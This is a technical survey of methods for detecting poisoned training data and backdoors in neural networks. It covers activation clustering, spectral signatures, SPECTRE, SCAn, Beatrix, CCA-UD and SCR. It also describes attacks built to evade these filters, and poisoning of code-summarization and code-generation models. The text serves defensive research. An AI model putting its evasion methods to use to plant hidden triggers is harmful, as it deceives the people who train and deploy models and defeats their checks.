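Another approach trains the detector against an adaptive attacker. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker alters images to increase the loss and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce it. Nobody can solve the game exactly, so the method uses many-step gradient attacks to approximate the best possible attacker, and its protection depends on how good that approximation is. Tramèr and colleagues found that when the attack used in training often misses adversarial examples, the resulting model does not resist stronger attacks.

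## Finding poisoned training data by clustering activations

A defender who suspects that a training set is poisoned can compare all the samples that share a label and look for a group that the network processes differently, whereas detectors for adversarial images judge one input at a time. In 2018, two teams published methods that do this using activations and require no data known to be clean. Activation Clustering divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. The spectral signature method ranks the samples in each class by how much they stand out and removes the highest-ranked ones.

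### One label for two reasons

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives poisoned and clean samples the same label for different reasons. It classifies a stop sign bearing a sticker as a speed-limit sign because it detects both stop-sign features and the sticker, so its activations should differ from those for a real speed-limit sign.

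To use this difference, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one. They then run every training sample through the network and record each one's activations in the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used only this layer, probably because early layers respond to simple features that are of little use for detecting poisoning.

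The remaining steps handle each label separately. Independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a mixture of statistically independent parts, compresses each profile to ten numbers. Clustering works badly without this step because distances between points are all similar in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two-means clustering then places two centres among the compressed profiles and assigns each profile to the nearer one. It moves each centre to the average of its profiles and reassigns the profiles, repeating until the assignments stop changing.

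### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

Two-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this.

The relative size test relies on a clean class splitting into two clusters of roughly equal size, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, any cluster with less than 20% of the class's samples is suspicious.

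The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the class's score is the average over all samples. A sample with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, and one with $a=4$ and $b=5$ scores 0.2. A high average means that the class really contains two groups, and the smaller one is then suspect. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

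Exclusionary reclassification takes longer because it requires training a new network without the suspect cluster. The defender then uses this network to classify the samples left out. Let $l$ be the number assigned to their given label, and $p$ the number assigned to the most common other class. If $l/p$ is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. For example, if the attacker labelled stop signs "speed limit", the new network should classify them as stop signs, so the defender also learns which class the poisoned samples came from.

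The table compares the tests on some of the classes Chen and colleagues examined, with and without poison. The "7, 8 or 9" class combines three digits under one label.

| Class | Poisoned share | Smaller cluster: poisoned / clean | Silhouette: poisoned / clean | $l/p$: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.2 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.4 |
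| Digit 4 | 15% | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.5 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 15% | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.7 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.8 |

Reclassification separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones by a wide margin. Cluster size and silhouette score are less dependable tests. The poisoned warning signs split 29/71 and the clean 4s split 30/70, so a defender who allowed for that much poison could hardly tell them apart by cluster size. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison.

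### Results on images and text

On handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attack relabelled each poisoned digit as the next one. With 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the samples as poisoned or clean, with an F1 score of 99.96%. The results were almost the same at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of only 15.8% with 10% poisoned and 86.4% with 33%. Poisoned and clean samples are evidently much easier to separate by the trained network's activations than by their pixels.

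Chen and colleagues also poisoned LISA, a dataset of US traffic signs filmed from a moving car, by adding a Post-it note to images of stop signs and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The method found every poisoned image, with no false alarms, when they made up 15% or 33% of the class. They could not test lower rates because the backdoor did not work at 10% or less.

In the text experiment, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method again sorted every sample correctly. A defender can check this result by looking at the most typical words in each cluster. In the smaller cluster, which had 479 reviews, these words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews.

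If a class has several natural subgroups, two-means might separate those subgroups instead of separating the poisoned data from the clean data. Chen and colleagues tested this with the combined class of 7s, 8s and 9s, poisoned with 6s or with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, with both stop signs and speed-limit signs. The F1 score was at least 99.68% in every case.

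Their explanation is that the network didn't have to distinguish a 7 from an 8, because both had the same label. It did have to distinguish both from a 6, and a poisoned 6 still activates the network much like an ordinary 6. This makes sense for images with a visible trigger and the wrong label. It gives less reason to expect clustering to detect clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned image belongs to its labelled class.

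After finding the poisoned samples, the defender can delete them and retrain from scratch, or restore their original labels and continue training. On digit images, continued training took 14 passes over the corrected samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole dataset. In a test that mixed clean and triggered images, continued training reduced the share of each class that the network misclassified from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

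### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned samples along a single direction in activation space. They argue that training should amplify a trigger because it strongly predicts the attacker's label. Even a one-pixel trigger then shifts the poisoned samples' activations away from those of the clean samples.

For each label, let $R(x_i)$ be the activation profile of sample $x_i$ in a chosen late layer, and $\bar R$ the average over the $n$ samples with that label. Subtracting the average from every profile and stacking the results as rows gives a matrix $M$. Its top right singular vector $v$ is the direction, of length 1, in which the centred profiles vary most. Each sample's outlier score is

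$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

or the squared distance from the average along that direction. If the defender thinks the attacker added at most $\varepsilon n$ poisoned samples, the method removes the $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ samples with the highest scores and retrains the network. It does this for every class, so it always discards some clean data, and it never has to decide whether a class is poisoned.

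The method works only if $v$ points roughly from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average profiles of the clean and poisoned samples, $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$ the gap between them, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance matrices, which describe how each group varies. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the covariance of the whole class is

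$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term, the signature, adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along the gap. If this addition is large enough, the direction of greatest variance must be close to the gap's direction.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. Suppose that less than half of the class is poisoned and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The method can then separate the groups if

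$$\|\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

"Separate" here means that a threshold on distance from the average along $v$ divides the groups, with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each on the wrong side. The required gap grows as the poison becomes rarer, from about 7.7$\sigma$ at 10% poison to 11$\sigma$ at 5% and 24$\sigma$ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that could replace the 6.

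They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images from one class to another, marking each image with a single pixel, an X or an L. In the 16 runs of their main results, the poisoned networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, that share was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on normal images stayed at 92% to 93%.

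The filter removed all the poison in nine of the 16 runs. In the worst run, which also had the weakest backdoor, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. That fits the argument about amplification, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger amplifies it less. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" to test whether more natural variation would hide the signature. The signature was still detectable. At most six poisoned images were missed in any run, and the backdoor's success rate after retraining was at most 0.3%. However, as in the experiments with merged digits, training with the merged label did not require the network to separate the subgroups.

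### A hundred samples on a line

An example with one activation per sample shows when the two methods succeed. Suppose a class contains 95 clean samples, whose activations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and five poisoned samples, whose activations are all 10. There is only one direction, so the outlier score is the squared distance from the overall mean of 0.5.

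A poisoned sample scores $(10-0.5)^2=90.25$. A clean sample at −3, about the most extreme value expected among 95, scores 12.25. The spectral method removes the seven samples with the highest scores ($1.5\times5$, rounded down), which include all five poisoned samples and two clean ones. Two-means puts the five poisoned samples in one cluster and the 95 clean ones in the other, with a silhouette score of about 0.89. Both methods succeed even though the gap of 10 is slightly smaller than the 11 that the proven condition requires.

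Now suppose the poisoned samples have the value 2 instead. The overall mean is 0.1, and each poisoned sample scores $(2-0.1)^2=3.61$. About six clean samples, those above 2 or below −1.8, will score higher, so removing the seven highest-scoring samples catches perhaps one of the five poisoned samples.

Two-means also fails, because splitting the clean group near its middle now gives tighter clusters than isolating the poison. One cluster has about 54 clean samples, and the other has about 41 clean samples and the five poisoned ones. These sizes look like those of a clean class, and the silhouette score of about 0.55 is much the same as for the clean samples alone. (All silhouette scores are higher here than in the real experiments, because clusters are easier to tell apart on a line than in ten dimensions.) Reclassification would not help either, since a new network would give most of the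 suspect cluster its original label.

### Rare poison and natural subgroups

Both methods depend on $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is one cluster's share of the data and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two clusters' centres. The spectral method follows the direction with the most variance, and two-means looks for the split that maximizes this quantity. Both can therefore pick out a natural subgroup instead of the poison.

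A class might consist of two equal subgroups whose means are 4 apart, such as cars seen from the front and from the side. The difference between them contributes $0.5\times0.5\times4^2=4$ to the variance. Poison at a distance of 10 contributes 4.75 if it makes up 5% of the class, but only 0.99 if it makes up 1%. At 1%, both methods would tend to find the two views of cars and miss the poison, even though the poison is much further away.

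*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of failure on CIFAR-10. With a one-pixel trigger, the spectral method cleaned the data when there were at least 512 poisoned images for 5,000 clean ones, but failed with 64 to 256. A backdoor trained with 125 poisoned images already worked on 63% of triggered images. When there were 64 to 256 poisoned images, the filter removed clean images instead, and the backdoor became stronger after retraining. Hayase and colleagues found that the clean images varied much more in other directions than in the one that separated the poison. Tran and colleagues had reported good results with 250 poisoned images, so the point of failure seems to depend on the trigger and the network.

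If the poison is hidden in a direction with less variance, a defender can examine several singular vectors instead of one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that summarize code. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor's average success rate was 97.8% after filtering with one to three vectors and 10.8% after filtering with 10 to 50. When 5% or 10% was poisoned, the average was above 75% for both groups, with no clear difference between them.

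No setting worked in every case. Against one type of trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with the usual setting, but only 4.3% of the time with the best one. A real defender does not know the poison rate, and so cannot easily choose the best setting. Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed was a weak guide to whether the backdoor survived. The amount of poison left in the data matters more, because even a small amount can be enough to keep the backdoor working.

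Poisoned samples may still form a distinct group at low poisoning rates, even if these methods do not find it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) computed silhouette scores for the true division into poisoned and clean samples, which a defender would not know. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.36 as poison fell from 5% to 0.3% of the whole training set. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 0.30 to 0.46. These scores are not comparable with the thresholds of Chen and colleagues because Tajalli and colleagues measured distances after a different kind of compression.

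### Too much poison, and poison without a trigger

Poison rates are easy to misread because some papers give them as a share of one class and others as a share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if an attacker relabels 1% of all images as one class, 9% of that class is poisoned. Relabeling 5% of all images poisons a third of the class, and relabeling 10% poisons half.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Activation Clustering caught 92% of the poisoned samples at 1% and 96% at 5%, but none at 10%, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. At the 10% rate, half of the class was poisoned, so the poisoned cluster was too large to be flagged.

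The spectral method's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then 0.55 as the poisoning rate rose. Part of this decline arises because Tamang ranked samples within each class before pooling them, so even a filter that put all the poison at the top of its class would score only about 0.85 at the middle rate and 0.78 at the highest. The score of 0.55 is still a failure, which Tamang does not explain, but the formula for $\tau_i$ suggests a reason. When half of the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned samples, so both groups get similar scores.

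Tamang also ran the methods on clean data. On chest X-rays, Activation Clustering raised no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. Those counts are consistent with a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 35/65 or 30/70 along some natural division, as the clean 4s did in the original experiments.

A filter that catches most of the poisoned images may still leave enough for a working backdoor. When 5% of the training set is poisoned, or 2,500 images, a filter that misses 4% of them leaves about 100, not far below the 125 that gave Hayase and colleagues a working backdoor. Tamang did not retrain the network after filtering, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger, which is about 86% if the backdoor is gone.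 In four attacks that used false labels and poisoned 1.5% or 5% of the training set, Activation Clustering changed this accuracy by less than one percentage point. The spectral method raised it from 50% to 78% in one attack and from 20% to 31% in another, both with 1.5% poisoned, but by less than three points with 5% poisoned.

Neither spectral signatures nor Activation Clustering works well if there is no trigger for the network to amplify. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in a training set with insecure code that did the same job, and left the written task descriptions unchanged. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for Activation Clustering. A tool that scans code for known security flaws scored 0.70 at the same poisoning rate. On clean data, one version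 of the clustering method flagged 61% of the samples as poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can recognize poison without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Tennis balls have a similar effect in the unaltered dataset. Both are features that predict a label, so a filter needs some assumption to tell which one an attacker added.

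Activation Clustering and spectral signatures assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples of one class form distinct groups in activation space. Natural features can also produce such groups. Attackers have since found ways to make poisoned samples hard to separate from clean ones, and researchers have developed new filters in response.

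## Poisoned data whose activations resemble clean data

In 2018, Tran and colleagues published spectral signatures and described the separation between poisoned and clean activations as a property of all known backdoor attacks. None of those attacks had been designed to avoid it. Within a year, two teams had published attacks that weakened the separation, one by controlling the model's training and the other by adding images to its training data. Defenders responded with filters that measure other differences between poisoned and clean activations, and attackers then designed poison that evades some of those filters.

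### An attacker who trains the model

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who poisons the data and also trains the model. During training, the attacker also trains a second network to distinguish poisoned from clean samples by their activations in the main network. The main network's loss rises when the second network succeeds, so the main network learns to give both groups similar activations while still responding to the trigger.

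In both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, one poisoning attack added a white square to 5% of the training images and gave those images a single target label. The poisoned images made up 31% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and 46% in GTSRB.

When the attacker trained the models in the ordinary way, Activation Clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the true groups and about 0 if the split is random, was at least 0.979. With the disguise, the index fell to between 0.0006 and 0.64. The spectral filter left 47% to 68% of the poison in the data with the disguise, compared with at most 2.4% without it. On the traffic signs, the filter did worse than chance. It discarded 69% of the target class but left more than half of the poison, whereas discarding as many images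 at random would have left about 31%.

This attack works only if the defender relies on activations from the attacker's model. The poisoned images still contain an ordinary white square, so a defender who has the data could train a new network and examine its activations. An experiment in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) suggests that this would help. The paper's defence trains its own model and steers poisoned and clean samples into separate branches. An attack that made the features of the two groups alike succeeded on 80.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images without the defence and 1.9% with it. According to the paper, the success rate fell because the resemblance transfers poorly to a model trained without the attacker's extra objective. Tan and Shokri's result is therefore most worrying for people who receive a finished model.

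### Backdoors that work on one class

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who can only contribute training data. They first showed why ordinary triggers are conspicuous. They added a trigger to 200 GTSRB images from a single class and changed the labels, which poisoned 0.5% of the training set. The trigger then worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but also on 55% of images across all classes and 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class. The network was evidently responding to the trigger and largely ignoring the rest of the image, so the triggered images had similar activations.

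The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) makes the trigger work on only one source class. The attacker also adds triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network's output has to depend on both the trigger and the object. With 2% mislabelled images and 1% of these "cover" images in GTSRB, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the source class and fewer than 5% of the others.

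Activation Clustering performed poorly on poisoned data whose activations resemble clean data. It had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes in GTSRB and 21.1% in CIFAR-10 to catch 95% of the attacked classes. Against ordinary triggers, it could catch 95% without flagging any clean class.

Tang and colleagues also built a detector for such attacks, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn). It treats the activation profile $r$ of a sample with label $t$ as a sum of two parts:

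$$r=\mu_t+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_t$ represents the class, such as one person's face, and $\varepsilon$ represents variation, such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class, because different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. The defender can therefore estimate the covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$ from a small clean set that covers all the classes.

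SCAn then tries to split each class into two groups with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The evidence for a split is

$$J_t=\sum_r\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

where $j$ is the group that contains $r$. Each term measures how much closer a sample is to its group's centre than to the centre of the whole class. The matrix $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which normal samples vary a lot, so a difference in lighting counts for less than an equally large but unusual difference. Any split brings samples closer to a centre, so SCAn flags a class only if its $J_t$ is far above the median for all classes.

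Using 1,000 clean images, SCAn detected 95% of the classes attacked with TaCT while flagging 0.15% of the clean classes in GTSRB and none in CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues tried to evade SCAn by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, retraining the network and measuring $J_t$ again. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, $J_t$ had not meaningfully decreased. This mainly shows that the search was too weak, because it changed only the trigger's appearance and not the rest of the poisoning strategy.

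Another of their attacks targeted several classes at once, which makes each one stand out less from the rest. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss attacked classes when there were eight or more triggers. But targeting more than half of the classes in ImageNet reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

### Removing natural variation with SPECTRE

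SPECTRE, the filter that Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses a different weakness of the early methods, which is that natural variation within a class can hide rare poison. It estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples in a class, then rescales every activation profile $h$:

$$\tilde h=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$$

This step, called whitening, gives the clean samples a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with more variance is suspicious. For example, suppose the class of cars seen from the front and from the side contains 1% poison at a distance of 10. Suppose also that each group has a variance of 1 in every direction and that the poison lies at a right angle to the difference between the two views. The variance is then about 5 along that difference and 2 along the direction of the poison, so the spectral method picks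 out the views instead of the poison. After whitening, the variances are about 1 and 2, and the poison stands out.

The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so the covariance estimate $\hat\Sigma$ has to be robust, meaning a minority of outliers can't change it much. An ordinary covariance matrix would include the variance that the poison adds, and whitening would then scale the variance along the poison's direction to 1, the same as in every other direction.

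SPECTRE also ranks samples differently. *Quantum Entropy Scoring*, as its title begins, is the source of its outlier score: *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) proposed a compromise between measuring distance in all directions and measuring it along one. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses the same score for models that many devices train together. It can be written as

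$$\tau=\frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\text{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|-1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\text{Tr}(Q)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$. If $\alpha=0$, every direction counts equally. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more and more on the direction of greatest variance, which is the only one that spectral signatures use. Values in between can catch poison that is spread over several directions.

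Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever one of the benchmark attacks had worked. Those attacks were not designed to evade SPECTRE.

### Weakening the separation with data alone

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, first tested four filters on six existing attacks, each with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000. SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poisoned images in each attack and discarded only 0.2% of the clean ones. Both SPECTRE and SCAn removed all of TaCT's poisoned images. Tang and colleagues had used a two-dimensional projection to illustrate how TaCT's poisoned activations overlap with clean ones, but groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in others.

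Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks that need no control over training. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. In both attacks, some of the triggered images keep their correct labels, as in TaCT, and the triggers in the training images are weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. The network therefore can't rely on the trigger alone during training, but the full trigger is still strong enough to activate the backdoor later.

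The table gives the attack's success rate after the defender has filtered the data and retrained the network. The first number in each pair is for an ordinary attack and the second is for a disguised one. The poison rate is the share of mislabelled images in the whole training set.

| Experiment | Attacker controls | Poison rate | Spectral signatures: ordinary / disguised | Activation Clustering: ordinary / disguised |
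|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri, CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Training and data | 5% | 1.1% / 97.3% | 1.7% / 76.4% |
| Tan and Shokri, CIFAR-10, VGG | Training and data | 5% | 1.5% / 97.3% | 1.9% / 96.2% |
| Tan and Shokri, GTSRB, DenseNet | Training and data | 5% | 0.0% / 89.9% | 0.0% / 91.4% |
| Tan and Shokri, GTSRB, VGG | Training and data | 5% | 0.3% / 90.3% | 1.1% / 74.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, blended picture | Some data | 0.3% | 58.6% / 62.0% | 87.8% / 76.0% |
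| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, patches | Some data | 0.3% | 1.3% / 93.1% | 1.1% / 97.5% |

When evaluating Activation Clustering, Tan and Shokri assume that the defender always removes the cluster with the higher share of poison, so a real defender might do worse than they report.

The last two rows are imperfect tests of the disguise. In the first of them, both filters already failed against the ordinary blended picture, and Activation Clustering removed none of it. In the last row, the ordinary attack used a different patch from the disguised one. When Qi and colleagues used the same patches without the correctly labelled images, Activation Clustering still removed no poison, while the spectral filter removed 63%, compared with 10% for the disguised attack. Activation Clustering was so weak at this low poison rate that the disguise was hardly necessary against it.

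SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the ordinary blended poison but only 6.9% of the disguised version (Adaptive-Blend), and 94.7% of the ordinary patch poison but none of the disguised version (Adaptive-Patch). After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still worked on 69% of triggered images and Adaptive-Patch on 95%. These results slightly overstate how well the filters work, because Qi and colleagues trained models with and without random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, and reported whichever gave the better defence.

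The disguise made the blended attack less effective. Without any filter, the ordinary version succeeded 89.0% of the time and the disguised version, Adaptive-Blend, 76.5%. Both disguised attacks also became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong response to the trigger despite the disguise. On VGG-16, whose last hidden layer has 512 neurons instead of 64, the spectral filter removed more than half of the poison from both attacks.

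### Correlations and the effect of a cluster

SCAn looks for two groups with different average activations. A trigger that changes from image to image can make the averages less informative, so Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed a detector that also uses correlations. (They are another group again, separate from the teams behind NIC and the LID detector.) A convolutional layer produces a set of maps, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every position in the image. If the rows of a matrix $v$ contain these maps, the Gram matrix is

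$$G=vv^\top$$

Each entry is the sum of the products of two maps at each position. Suppose a normal image activates one feature on the left and another on the right, so that their maps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the entry for the pair is 0. If a triggered image activates both features on the left, both maps are $(1,0)$ and the entry is 1. Each feature has the same total activation in both images, so a detector that used only totals would miss the change.

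The expected value of $xx^\top$ for a list of activations $x$ is $\mu\mu^\top+S$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $S$ the covariance, so two groups with the same mean can have different Gram matrices. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying, which gives more weight to the strongest ones.

Beatrix uses clean images of the predicted class to find each entry's median and median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). It then adds up how far a new image's entries fall beyond ten such deviations from the median. With 30 clean images per class, Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1% against backdoors whose trigger is different for every image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It could still identify the attacked class when 16% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

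Beatrix misses much of the data poisoned by Adaptive-Blend, even though that attack predates Beatrix and was not designed to evade Gram matrices. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Beatrix detected 40.8% of these poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 7.0% on Tiny ImageNet. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) report that Beatrix fails when a layer has more than about 9,000 values.

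Guo and colleagues' filter, CCA-UD, tests how a suspicious group of activations affects the network. It first uses density-based clustering, which joins samples that have enough close neighbours and treats sparse areas as borders. Unlike two-means, this method does not need the number of clusters set in advance and works when their sizes differ greatly, so it can isolate a small amount of poison even if the clean class splits into several subgroups.

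The next step determines which clusters are poisoned. CCA-UD subtracts the average activations of a few clean samples of the suspect class from the average activations of the cluster. It then adds the difference to the activations of clean samples from other classes and runs the rest of the network. If the network assigns most of these samples to the suspect class, the cluster probably contains a trigger. For example, adding the difference between side and front views of cars should not make the network classify a bird as a car, but adding the activations of a trigger might.

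Guo and colleagues report that CCA-UD was effective in all their tests, which covered five kinds of image, mislabelled and clean-label poison, and triggers that depended on the source class or the individual image. The early filters were designed for a narrower range of attacks. Testing a cluster's effect also deals with natural subgroups more directly than testing its size. But CCA-UD still works only if its first step finds a cluster that is mostly poison. If Adaptive-Blend scatters the poison among the clean samples, the cluster averages will contain little of the trigger, and the second step will probably find nothing.

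### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Defenders now often test against attacks on latent separability, which make the activations of poisoned and clean data hard to tell apart. *TED-LaST* (2025), for example, is a detector built for attacks that combine several ways of doing this. It uses the labels of known samples to analyse how an input relates to its neighbours, and weights some layers more than others.

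Yang and colleagues' filter SCR goes further than SPECTRE in removing natural variation, by building a separate clean comparison for each sample. It tries to reproduce the sample's activations $h$ as a weighted average of the activations $h_j$ of 30 clean samples of the same class:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|h-\sum_j w_jh_j\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2\qquad\text{with } w_j\ge0,\ \sum_j w_j=1$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalizes averages that rely on only a few samples. The average for a side view of a car will come mainly from other side views, and subtracting it leaves the part that the clean samples can't explain.

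A large remainder might only mean that the clean set contains no similar car. SCR therefore checks whether the remainders of many samples in a class shift in the same direction, and it examines a class further only if this shared shift is unusually large compared with other classes. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the remainder instead of its direction, the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70%. Without the comparison between classes, SCR flagged about half of all clean images.

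They also tested two filters from 2025. FLARE combines activations from many layers. AGPD uses activation gradients, which measure how small changes in the activations would affect the network's output. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each filter caught, first for Adaptive-Blend and then for TaCT. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
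|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | wrong class / wrong class | wrong class / wrong class | wrong class / wrong class |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 91.8% | 17.2% / 85.2% | 56.0% / 89.0% |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 46.5% | 13.6% / 3.2% | 7.0% / 35.0% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 88.1% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AGPD | 97.0% / 95.2% | 94.2% / 0.0% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
| SCR | 98.6% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% |

AGPD's results on Tiny ImageNet are of little use, because it also flagged about a third of the clean images. SCR's false positive rate was at most 5.9% in these six tests. Retraining after SCR reduced the attack success rate to below 1% on each dataset, averaged over all the attacks that Yang and colleagues tried.

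SCAn failed against TaCT in Yang and colleagues' tests, although Tang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that it worked well. It also failed there against an ordinary patch at a 1% poison rate, so the cause is probably the test setup rather than TaCT's disguise. This may be because Yang and colleagues gave SCAn only 300 clean images for CIFAR-10, while Tang and colleagues had used 1,000.

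SPECTRE had an advantage in these tests because Yang and colleagues gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned samples. Its drop to 17.2% on CIFAR-100 may be due to the number of poisoned images. At a poison rate of 1%, the class had 500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, and a robust estimate requires most of the samples to be clean.

SCR has the best results so far against Adaptive-Blend, but its CIFAR-10 test was easier than the original. It used 500 mislabelled images instead of 150, which makes the attack easier to detect. The table also covers only attacks designed for older filters, though Yang and colleagues separately test an attack aimed at SCR itself. Poisoning many classes at once might be a particular problem for SCR because, like SCAn, it identifies a poisoned class by comparing it with the others. Yang and colleagues assume a single target class and leave attacks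 with several targets to future work.

### Why poisoned samples separate

Qi and colleagues suggest two complementary reasons why the activations of poisoned and clean images separate. The trigger has to outweigh an image's real content to change the prediction, so the network may learn a response to the trigger that is strong enough to dominate the activations. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the features it uses for normal images, in which case training does not push it to process the two groups similarly. Both explanations apply when the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, as it was in most early experiments.

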